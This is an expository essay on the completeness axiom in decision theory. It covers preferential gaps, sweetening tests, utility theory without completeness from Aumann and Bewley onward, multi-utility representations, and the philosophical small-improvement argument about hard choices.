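# Arguing against the completeness axiom: the history of the debate and what it establishes

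## What the completeness axiom says

The completeness axiom is an assumption about preferences that economists and decision theorists make when they model choice. Under this axiom, for any two options, an agent (a person, a firm, perhaps a machine) weakly prefers the first to the second, or the second to the first, or both. The agent therefore either prefers one option or is exactly indifferent between them, even if the options are as different as a career and a marriage. Most of standard economics relies on the axiom, because without it an agent's preferences do not fit on a single scale of utility. Economists and philosophers have disputed it since the 1940s. Some doubt that anyone's preferences are complete, and others doubt that rationality requires them to be.

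### Preference, indifference and the gap

In this literature, a preference is a comparison the agent makes with everything taken into account, so the description of an option must include whatever matters to her. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a choice between coffee and beer. Someone may be unable to say which she prefers until she knows whether it is breakfast time. This doesn't violate completeness, because the description "a cup of coffee" leaves out most of what matters to her.

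Logicians usually take weak preference, "X is at least as preferred as Y", as the basic comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives two others from it. An agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. She is indifferent when each is at least as preferred as the other. In the remaining case, neither is at least as preferred as the other, and she has a preferential gap.

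| Is X at least as preferred as Y? | Is Y at least as preferred as X? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She prefers X |
| No | Yes | She prefers Y |
| Yes | Yes | She is indifferent |
| No | No | She has a preferential gap |

Completeness rules out only the bottom row. In other words, it lets us infer that if the agent does not prefer X to Y, then Y is at least as preferred as X. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) finds no logical ground for this inference. (He writes about judgements of value, but the logic is the same.) "X is at least as good as Y" and "Y is at least as good as X" can both be false. The answer to each question is then a definite no, and anyone who insists that at least one answer must be yes needs to give a reason.

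### The egg and the album

Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. We can't tell from this alone whether she is indifferent between them or has a gap in her preferences. Watching her choose may not help, since in either case she might take the egg on one occasion and the album on another.

We can find out by making one option slightly better, which philosophers call sweetening it. (Making it slightly worse is souring.) Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar. She likes money, so she prefers A+ to A. The test is whether she also prefers A+ to the album.

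If she was indifferent between the egg and the album, she must prefer A+ to B. A+ is at least as preferred as A, and A is at least as preferred as B, so A+ is at least as preferred as B. B cannot also be at least as preferred as A+, because then A would be at least as preferred as A+, and she prefers A+ to A. This reasoning assumes that weak preference is transitive, which few people in the dispute deny. So when an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes her prefer it. If she valued two eggs equally, for example, taping a dollar to one would make her prefer that one.

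In the album case, the agent may well not prefer A+, which is A plus a dollar, to B. If she doesn't, she was not indifferent between A and B. She has a preferential gap between A and B, and another between A+ and B.

The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes the full pattern with a fourth option, B+, a slightly better version of B. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B, between A+ and B, or between A and B+. Hare calls such an agent "insensitive to mild sweetening". The word "mild" is needed because she might well prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. So if one improvement produces a preference, that does not prove she was indifferent before. She was indifferent only if every improvement, however small, would have produced one. *Hard Choices Made Harder* calls the attitude "ambivalence" and also uses insensitivity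 to mild sweetening to distinguish it from indifference. Ambivalence suggests anguish, and Hare allows that the state may be turbulent, but the definition of a gap does not require the agent to suffer. Whether people have such attitudes, and are entitled to them, is the subject of the small-improvement argument against the axiom.

A theorist can eliminate gaps by starting from strict preference and defining indifference as its absence. The bottom row of the table is then empty, and everyone's preferences are complete. But the agent with the egg and the album now counts as indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, even though she prefers A+ to A. Her preferences now violate transitivity instead of completeness, so a utility function still can't represent them.

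### The four axioms and their theorem

Completeness owes much of its importance to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities; a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
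- Transitivity: weak preference carries over along a chain. An agent for whom X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, must also find X at least as preferred as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.
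- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough for her to prefer it to Y, and some other gamble between them is bad enough for her to prefer Y. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that the faintest chance of it outweighs everything else.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome so that one lottery is at least as preferred as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the egg has a utility of 10 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, a 30 per cent chance of the egg has an expected utility of 3. The preferences determine the function except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale. The function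 describes preferences the agent already has, so she need not calculate anything or want a thing called utility.

In the proof, completeness and transitivity let the theorist rank a finite number of outcomes from worst to best. She gives the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For each outcome in between, she looks for a probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst that would make the agent indifferent between that gamble and having the outcome for certain. That probability becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets her replace the outcomes in any larger lottery with their matching gambles.

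To find the album's utility, we can offer the agent a choice between keeping the album and taking a gamble that gives her either both the egg and the album, the best outcome, or neither, the worst. She takes the gamble if the chance of getting both is 99 per cent, and keeps the album if it is 1 per cent. If her preferences are complete and satisfy the other axioms, there is an exact probability in between at which she is indifferent. If her preferences have a gap, there may instead be a range of probabilities, for example from 40 to 70 per cent, within which she prefers neither option and small changes in the odds do not give her a preference. There is then no reason to choose one number in that range over the others as the album's utility.

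The problem does not depend on probabilities. Suppose some utility function u fit the agent's preferences among A, A+ and B, giving a higher number to the option she prefers in a pair and equal numbers when she has no preference between them.

1. She has no preference between A and B, so u(A) = u(B).
2. She has no preference between A+ and B, so u(A+) = u(B).
3. It follows that u(A+) = u(A), but she prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A).

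An example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the same difficulty. A woman called Jill writes her options on lined paper, putting better options on higher lines and options between which she is indifferent on the same line. Any numbering of the lines that increases towards the top is a utility function. Completeness guarantees that every option has a line, and transitivity guarantees that it has only one. The album would have to share a line with both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, but those two are on different lines.

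Without completeness, a weaker numerical representation is still possible. If A is assigned 1, B 1.5 and A+ 2, then whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. The converse fails, because B has a higher number than A although she does not prefer it. Someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which differences reflected her preferences. The game theorist Robert Aumann, who doubted the axiom, worked with one-way functions of this kind in 1962.

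### Choosing when nothing is best

An agent with a gap in her preferences can still choose sensibly if she stops looking for the best option. Sen distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as preferred as everything else available, and maximal if nothing available is preferred to it. Every optimal option is maximal, but when the agent has to choose between the egg and the album, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

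If A+ is added to the menu, the agent has a reason to reject the plain egg, since she could have the egg and a dollar. A+ and the album are both maximal, there is still no optimal option, and she may take either. She can't follow the rule "choose the best" here, but she can follow "choose something that nothing beats" on any finite menu, as long as her strict preferences don't run in a circle.

Her choices will differ in one respect from those of an agent with complete and transitive preferences. From a menu of A and B she may choose either. If A+ is added, she may still choose B but may no longer choose A. This violates property β, a condition on choice listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires that if two options are both choosable from a menu, adding more options must leave both choosable or neither. An agent who was indifferent between A and B would satisfy property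 β, because she would prefer A+ to both. Comparing an agent's choices across menus can therefore reveal whether she is indifferent or has a preference gap, which her choice between A and B alone does not.

Sen illustrates the use of maximality with Buridan's ass, which, in the old story, starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. One stack may well have been larger, but the ass did not need to know which. Both stacks were maximal, and starvation was not, because the ass had every reason to prefer either stack to starving.

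More information would have closed the gap in the ass's preferences. Other gaps may close in more than one way, with nothing to determine in advance which way the agent will go, and some may never close. As an example of a gap that may never close, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Sen's example is a man who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. He may think it through as fully as possible and still conclude that neither course is at least as good as the other. Sen insists that this conclusion would come from reasoning, not laziness. He also warns against confusing it with the lack of a common unit of measurement. Apples and bananas have no common unit, yet a person who loves bananas and hates apples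 has no trouble choosing.

The axiom makes no such distinctions. It applies to the agent's current preferences, so a gap in them violates it even if she will close that gap next week. She may have to choose before she has finished judging the options, which Sen calls "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997).

### Four claims about completeness

People who defend completeness, or attack it, may have any of four claims in mind:

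1. People's preferences are in fact complete.
2. Rational preferences must be complete.
3. Completeness is a good assumption for a model.
4. Capable artificial agents will have complete preferences.

Two standard economics textbooks interpret the axiom differently. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hal Varian's textbook presents the axioms of utility theory as assumptions about the preferences people actually have, while Andreu Mas-Colell and his co-authors present completeness and transitivity as axioms of rationality. The same chapter reports that few economists think the axioms are universally true. Some regard them as good approximations, and most use them as the usual starting point for theorising. This is the third claim, and it can hold even if the first is false. A model that assumes every shopper has complete preferences may predict the price of bread well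 even if some shoppers could not rank two jobs or two possible spouses.

The chapter takes a middle position on the second claim. It says that being unable to rank some options is not irrational, but suggests that completeness may mark the boundary of rational choice, because people who cannot compare alternatives cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. This seems right about the final step of a choice but too strong about the rest. An agent who faces A, A+ and B has a good reason to turn down A, and lacks a reason only when she has to pick between A+ and B.

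The fourth claim is a prediction about what designers, training and competition will produce. The best-known support for it is the coherence argument. According to this argument, capable agents will avoid courses of action that leave them worse off by their own standards, and so will come to act as expected utility maximisers.

An argument can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. A psychologist who showed that people have gaps in their preferences would refute the first claim but not the second, because people can fail to meet a requirement of rationality. A philosopher who showed that gaps are rationally permissible would refute the second, but machines might still have complete preferences because their makers wanted them or because training happened to favour them. If an engineer built a highly capable agent with lasting gaps, that would count heavily against the fourth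 claim, but someone who believed the second could reply that the agent was capable without being fully rational.

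## Utility theory without completeness, from 1944 to today

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expressed reservations about completeness in the 1944 book that introduced their theory of utility. They asked readers to "for the moment accept the picture" of an individual with complete preferences, in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke (2017) quote at length in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. They also conceded that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for people who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor say that the two are equally desirable.

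Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give a medical example. A patient must choose between a treatment that should give her another 20 years at 70 per cent of full quality of life and one that should give her 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, but she may see no reason to let that calculation determine her preference.

### Aumann's one-way utility

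Robert Aumann was the first economist to build a utility theory for people with incomplete preferences, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life, but unlike them, he found it hard to accept even as a norm. Some choices are so hypothetical that people will never face them, and they may feel unable to give an honest answer. Others are too complex for intuition, and people may prefer to make no decision at all. People may also be willing to make only rough comparisons. For example, someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which they would switch. Aumann asked whether it was "rational" to force a decision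 in such cases.

A defender of the axiom can reply to the first two cases that an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would form a preference even about remote or complicated options. The cocoa drinker's case is harder to dismiss, because he already knows what all three drinks taste like and the arithmetic is trivial. Completeness and continuity together require him to have an exact break-even point, and it isn't obvious what mistake he would be making if he had none.

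Aumann showed that much of utility theory survives without the completeness axiom. An agent who satisfies suitable versions of the other axioms still has a utility function, and the utility of a lottery is still the average of the utilities of its outcomes. Any option she prefers to another has a higher utility, but an option can have a higher utility without being preferred. So if she picks whatever has the highest utility on a menu, she will never pick an option when she prefers something else on the menu.

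However, the agent's preferences no longer determine a single function, even after we fix its zero and unit. Two of Aumann's functions for the same agent can rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and her preferences give no basis for choosing between the functions.

In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) withdrew Theorem B as he had stated it and showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences, or if one strengthens the "archimedean" assumption, a condition related to continuity that rules out infinitely large differences in value. Theorem C needed a matching change. Aumann added a one-page corrigendum in 2019. His doubts about completeness as a norm do not depend on the theorems he corrected in 1964.

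### Bewley and the status quo

Whereas Aumann wrote about lotteries with known odds, the Yale economist Truman Bewley was interested in events whose odds nobody knows. His 1986 discussion paper, later published in a journal as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A prospect is risky if we know the probabilities of its outcomes and uncertain if we don't.

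Standard theory gives this distinction little importance because it assigns every rational agent a single set of odds in either case. Bewley thought this was hard to square with how people behave. If two business partners with the same aims and information disagree about an uncertain investment, and each maximises expected utility, they must disagree about the probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other. Yet people often disagree about joint decisions and seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. They might decline to bet because each suspects the other of knowing something more, but Bewley found this difficult to reconcile with how fond people usually are of their own decisions.

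His remedy was to drop completeness and keep the other standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. The agent then has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and she prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Her preferences among outcomes and among lotteries with known odds remain complete.

Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a regulator approves a new drug, and the agent's probabilities for approval run from 0.3 to 0.6. (The stakes are small enough to treat cents as units of utility.) She will buy the ticket for 25 cents, because she expects a gain even if the probability is 0.3, and she will sell one for 65 cents. At 45 cents, buying has an expected gain of 15 cents if the probability is 0.6 and an expected loss of 15 cents if it is 0.3, so she prefers neither buying nor refusing.

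Bewley needed a further assumption to say what she does at 45 cents. He assumed that she stays with the status quo unless she prefers the alternative, and he called this inertia. It explains why the partners don't bet. If the other partner's probabilities run from 0.5 to 0.8, he will buy a ticket only for less than 50 cents, and she will sell it only for more than 60. They trade only if one partner's lowest probability is above the other's highest.

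Inertia does not follow from rationality, as Bewley admitted. He claimed only that the two are compatible, and even this took some work, because it is unclear what the status quo is for an agent who has planned her whole life in advance. He offered three versions of the assumption:

- When something happens that the agent had given no chance of happening, she keeps to her earlier plan unless she prefers a new one.
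- When she expects new options to arrive, she plans to use them only if doing so is an improvement. Bewley proved that a plan of this kind can be undominated, meaning that no other plan is better under every distribution in the set, provided that the new options are suitably independent of the rest of her life.
- When she has simply not thought about some new option, she ignores it unless taking it up would be an improvement from where she then stands.

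The last version is the most realistic and the hardest to defend. Bewley used an example to show that an agent cannot always safely ignore unlikely options. A woman borrows against next year's income, which may be low or high, and puts the probability of a low income between one sixth and one third. There is a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance. If she ignores this chance when deciding how much to borrow, and the offer comes, inertia leads her to turn it down, because the insurance is a bad buy if the probability is one sixth. Borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to buy a little insurance if offered it would have been better under every probability she entertains, however unlikely the offer. Bewley concluded that the defence of this version must rest on what a sensible person with limited foresight would do, and that "there seems to be little more that one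 can say."

He also distinguished two ideas of rationality that economists tend to conflate. The first is that a rational person's behaviour serves whatever preferences she has, and the second is that all behaviour reveals a preference. If we accept only the first, an agent can be rational even though some of her choices are erratic because they serve no goal. If we accept the second, we will find no gaps in her preferences, because whatever she picks counts as what she prefers. The economist Michael Mandler later turned this difference into a dilemma for defenders of the completeness axiom.

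### A set of utility functions

Bewley's set of probabilities has a counterpart for tastes. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001; journal version 2004) represents an agent's incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, which theorists call a multi-utility representation.

We can see how it works by scoring three options on love and money. A scores 0 on love and 10 on money. A+ also scores 0 on love but slightly more than 10 on money, and B scores only on love. The agent has two utility functions. The money-leaning function gives love a weight of 0.4 and money a weight of 0.6, and the love-leaning function reverses the weights.

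| Option | Love | Money | Money-leaning utility | Love-leaning utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A+ has a higher utility than A on both functions, so she prefers it to A. B has a lower utility than A and A+ on the money-leaning function and a higher one on the love-leaning function, so she has a preferential gap between B and each of them. This is the same pattern as with the egg and the album, but here we can also measure the gap. The money in A would have to rise from 10 to 15 for its love-leaning utility to match B's, or fall below about 6.7 for B to have the higher utility on both functions. If she had used only one function, with equal weights, A and B would have tied at 5 and the extra unit of money in A+ would have broken the tie.

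The theorem of Dubra and colleagues gives the conditions under which some set of functions will fit an agent. It covers lotteries over any finite set of prizes and over many infinite ones, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. (The technical condition is that the prizes form a compact metric space.) The axioms concern weak preference:

- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as preferred as itself.
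- Transitivity: as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Independence: p is at least as preferred as q exactly when a mixture of p with some third lottery is at least as preferred as the same mixture of q with that lottery.
- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as preferred as its partner in another, and the sequences converge to p and q, then p is at least as preferred as q.

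Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

p is at least as preferred as q ⇔ Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Here p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to prize x, and the sums are expected utilities. With infinitely many prizes, integrals may replace the sums. If the preferences are complete, one utility function is enough, and the representation reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

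The argument relies mainly on independence. Because a shared ingredient makes no difference, the comparison of p with q depends only on which probabilities we would have to shift, and by how much, to turn q into p. The shifts that the agent finds at least as good as no change form a cone, meaning that they stay acceptable when scaled up or down or combined. Each utility function corresponds to a flat boundary through the space of possible shifts, separating those that raise expected utility from those that lower it. If preferences are complete, the cone fills one side of a single boundary, but if there are gaps, the cone is narrower and it takes several boundaries to enclose it, perhaps infinitely many.

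The set U is unique except for changes that don't affect any preference. For instance, we could add the equal-weights function to the example, because it is the average of the two existing functions and so ranks any two options the same way whenever both of those functions agree.

Theorists treat ties differently. If the money in A rises to exactly 15, A scores higher than B on the money-leaning function and the same on the other. Under the theorem above, the agent now prefers A, because an option only has to score higher on one function and no lower on the other. Under a rule like Bewley's, which requires a higher score on every function, she has no preference until the money passes 15. Karni and Vierø trace the difficulty to a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971. Trivial cases aside, if weak preference is preserved in the limit and strict preference is preserved under small enough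 changes in the options, then preferences over a connected set of options must be complete. To allow incomplete preferences, a theorist has to give up one of these conditions or define weak preference differently.

An agent with several utility functions need not behave like someone who has settled on one of them. Suppose a compromise, C, scores 4.5 on love and 4.5 on money, and so has a utility of 4.5 on both functions. C is ahead of A on one function and behind on the other, and the same is true of C and B, so she may choose C from a menu of A, B and C. Someone with a single weighting of love and money would never choose C, because A or B would always have a utility of at least 5.

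This changes if the menu also includes a fair coin toss between A and B. The toss has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so she prefers it to C, even though she prefers neither A nor B to C. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has objected to this consequence of multi-utility theories.

### Gaps in both beliefs and tastes

Bewley's agent knows her tastes but is unsure of the odds. The agent with the love and money scores is unsure of her tastes, even though the outcome of each option is certain. A person deciding whether to move abroad for a new job may be unsure of both her tastes and the odds.

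*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) describes two ways to represent a person with incomplete preferences. The first uses a set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions, and any distribution can be paired with any utility function. This is convenient when someone has assessed beliefs and tastes separately, but Nau finds no compelling axioms behind it. The second uses a set of specified pairs, each consisting of one probability distribution and one utility function. This can preserve connections between beliefs and tastes that are lost in the first. On a flood committee, for example, the member who thinks a flood most likely may also be the one who cares most about preventing it.

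Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane axiomatised the representation by pairs in 1995. This representation is much harder to handle mathematically, because the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.2 and the utility of a prize is 0.25 on one pair, and that they are 0.8 and 0.75 on another, with utilities running from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. If we average the two pairs' expected utilities, rain gets a probability of 0.5, but the prize is worth 0.65 if it rains and 0.35 if it stays dry, even though its value did not depend on the weather in either pair. The set of pairs may therefore have holes or fall into separate pieces, so the argument from flat boundaries does not apply directly. Seidenfeld and his co-authors instead used transfinite induction, a method of proof that runs through infinitely many steps in order.

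Nau's approach is simpler. He first allows the value of a prize to depend on the state of the world, which makes the set convex again, so that it contains all its own averages. He then adds the usual axiom that the ranking of prizes is the same in every state. This axiom separates beliefs from tastes when preferences are complete, but Nau shows that without completeness it guarantees only that the set contains at least one proper pair. He has to strengthen the axiom to represent preferences by such pairs alone. So one cannot drop completeness and leave the other axioms unchanged, because some of them imply less when there are fewer preferences for them to apply to.

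Karni and Vierø measure incompleteness differently depending on whether it comes from beliefs or tastes. For beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds. The agent with the drug ticket cannot rank it against any lottery with a winning probability between 0.3 and 0.6, so her incompleteness is 0.3, the width of that range. For tastes, they compare a lottery with guaranteed sums of money. If someone cannot rank a coin toss for 100 dollars against any guaranteed sum from 35 to 45 dollars, her incompleteness is 10 dollars. In their model of a simple investment decision, greater incompleteness makes the investor slower to respond to price changes and her portfolio harder to predict.

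Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that a set of probabilities may reflect a lack of confidence in one's estimates, and a set of utilities a lack of confidence in one's tastes, perhaps because one has not had time to think them through. Many gaps in preference would then be temporary. Aumann's cocoa drinker fits this description less easily, since he may be confident that he has no break-even point.

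### Uses of the weaker theory

Incomplete preferences are easiest to accept in groups. If the money-leaning and love-leaning functions belong to a husband and wife, the couple agree that A+ is better than A but disagree about where B ranks. Economists often rank social outcomes this way, using the Pareto criterion, which counts one outcome as better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked. A theory of incomplete preferences lets economists study a coalition or a committee without first deciding how much weight each member should get. The case for incomplete preferences in an individual is weaker because, unless her values conflict as the two spouses' do, she has only one point of view.

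Economists also hoped to explain why people often stay with what they have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found in experiments that people stick disproportionately with the existing option, and records of faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes pointed the same way. Gaps in preference could account for this, because an employee with a gap between two health plans may not prefer the other plan even when it becomes slightly cheaper. But a gap alone would still leave her free to switch, so the explanation also has to assume inertia, meaning that she keeps her current plan unless she prefers another. The trouble of switching would also explain why she doesn't switch for a small saving. One could test this by offering both plans to a new employee who has neither. If she still has no preference after small changes in the premium,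 the trouble of switching can't be the reason.

Bewley was concerned with ambiguity, or uncertainty about the odds, and here his theory has a strong rival in which preferences are complete. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed it in 1989. Their agent also has a set of probabilities but judges each option by its lowest expected utility. The two theories differ when the agent already bears a risk. Suppose she stands to lose a dollar in an event whose probability she puts between 0.3 and 0.6. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent considers the worst case and will pay almost 60 cents for insurance. Bewley's agent will pay less than 30, because insurance is better at every probability only if it costs less than that. Bewley thought this might explain why so many insurance markets do not exist. He mentioned experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth in which people offered less for insurance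 against an event of vague probability than others asked to provide it, even when the buyers were the ones who stood to lose.

Bewley wrote that he had come to the subject out of "exasperation and defeat" in trying to explain why wages are rigid. He suggested that a firm and its workers may share all their information and agree on what would be a fair division, yet still honestly disagree about what fairness requires when business prospects are hard to assess. Each side can then exaggerate its view without fear of exposure. Strikes and lockouts make exaggeration costly, and simple long-term contracts reduce the occasions for it. Bewley offered this explanation as speculation, and it relies on the vagueness of the situation at least as much as on incomplete preferences.

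### Evidence and the cost in predictions

The evidence that people's preferences have gaps is only suggestive. Cailloux and Destercke cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at 750,000 dollars a year and a partial one at 250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. They asked another 170 people to name the cost that would make the plans equally attractive, and only 12 per cent gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude from such reversals that people often lack a clear preference. But people may instead form a definite preference in response to each question and change it when asked the next.

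Karni and Vierø describe a more direct test, which Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl published in 2019. Subjects compared a bet with unknown odds to a series of lotteries with the same prizes and known odds. Each time, they could choose the bet, the lottery or a 50–50 mixture of the two. Because the lotteries had different odds, a subject should be indifferent between the bet and at most one of them, so repeated choices of the mixture suggest a gap in her preferences. She might instead enjoy mixing, but then she should be willing to pay a little to keep the mixture. About half the subjects chose it several times and, in some instances, refused to pay. People with gaps would be expected to behave this way, although some subjects may just have wanted to avoid deciding.

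The weaker theory often leaves choice undetermined. From the menu of A, A+ and B, we can predict that the agent will not take A, and nothing more. Two agents with identical preferences may take different options, so we learn little about an agent's preferences from her choice. The more functions or probabilities we put in the set, the fewer options we can exclude, so a theorist who makes the set large enough can accommodate almost anything. Bewley acknowledged that one might see this as a defect, but he replied that indeterminate choice may be a real feature of economic life, in which case economists will have to accommodate it somehow. The predictions that replace the lost ones come mostly from inertia, which is useful only when we can identify the status quo. Even Daniel Ellsberg's famous experiments, in which people avoided bets with unknown odds, neither confirm nor contradict Bewley's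 theory, because it does not predict which of the bets people will choose.

In 1986 Bewley saw no reason to burden statistics with the ambiguities of incomplete preferences, and he recommended Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory to statisticians instead. He later found a statistical use for his own theory. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) used an agent's degree of aversion to uncertainty to derive a range of estimates for a regression, a standard method of relating one quantity to others. The range has the same properties as an ordinary confidence region, which statisticians already report in place of a single number.

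## Hard choices and the small-improvement argument

Aumann used examples to support his doubts about completeness as a norm. Philosophers have built what they call the small-improvement argument from similar examples. Joseph Raz published the best-known one in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts it. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. They don't seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

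### The argument and its origin

The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the small-improvement argument in 1954. In 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave it a memorable form in 1974, in a passage that Thomas Raleigh (2023) quotes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. In his example, a woman has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, but she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. If she were indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, she would have to prefer $1,500 to her virtue. She doesn't, and de Sousa chose to call the alternatives incomparable. In the 1980s Raz applied the argument to judgements of value, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements.

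The argument owes its name to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, called it the strongest existing argument for incomparability. In her example, A is a career as a corporate lawyer and B a career as a philosopher, with the details chosen so that neither is better. A+ is the same legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary. In terms of preference, the argument is:

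1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, then she prefers A+ to B.
5. So she is not indifferent between A and B (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So she has a preferential gap between A and B, and her preferences are incomplete (from 1 and 5).

Premise 4 is the step that relies on transitivity. It applies PI-transitivity, the principle that if an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she prefers X to Z. This principle follows from the transitivity of weak preference.

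Some versions of the argument seem not to need PI-transitivity. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang supposes that the two careers are equally good and then substitutes one for the other in a comparison with A+. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter write the same supposition with an equals sign and claim that the rest follows by logic alone. Raleigh objects that the equals sign does not stand for identity here. Two different careers can be equally good, so substituting one for the other in every comparison requires a substantive principle, and that principle entails PI-transitivity.

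The six steps describe one agent. To show that rationality permits gaps, a philosopher must also claim that a rational agent can have the attitudes in premises 1 to 3, and that rationality requires PI-transitivity. Otherwise a defender of the axiom can agree that the agent has a gap but call her irrational.

### Four explanations of the same case

Raz accepts the conclusion and calls the careers incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and there is nothing further to find out about how they compare. He thinks that some people have good reason to treat certain goods this way. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month may well be indignant. According to Raz, part of being a true companion is believing that companionship and money are incomparable. He does not claim that companionship is worth more, because that would imply that anyone who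 took the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks they are still comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She compares her opponents to someone who has only the concepts "better" and "worse" and would therefore mistake equally good things for incomparable ones.

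Chang argues from a chain of comparisons. Suppose Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. A series of sculptors starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with each earlier sculptor in turn, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". Similar steps would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

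Chang has a practical motive for wanting a fourth relation, parity. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012), she argues that a choice gets its justification from how the options compare in the respects that matter to it. On this view, if the two careers were incomparable, nobody could justify choosing either. Those who accept Sen's rule of choosing an option that no other option beats have less need of parity, since both careers pass that test.

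The philosopher and economist John Broome thinks such cases are vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the musical one, worse, or equally good. Premises 1 and 3 are then not strictly true. The claim that the legal career is better is indeterminate, and we mistake this for its being false.

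Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. Suppose we improve a legal career step by step, from clearly worse than the musical career to clearly better. If the careers in the middle are incomparable with the musical one, we would expect the upper edge of this middle range to be vague. At that edge, it is false that the musical career is better, but not false that the legal career is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that this asymmetry is enough to make the legal career better, so the edge can't be vague. Critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle, which weaken his case according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

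Even without the principle, vagueness is a problem for the small-improvement argument. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Chang has conceded that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she replies that stipulation fully settles borderline cases and not hard choices. Once we agree to count a borderline man as bald, nothing is left to dispute, but if we agreed to count the legal career as better, Chang thinks we would still face the question of how the two careers really compare. She calls this a "resolutional remainder".

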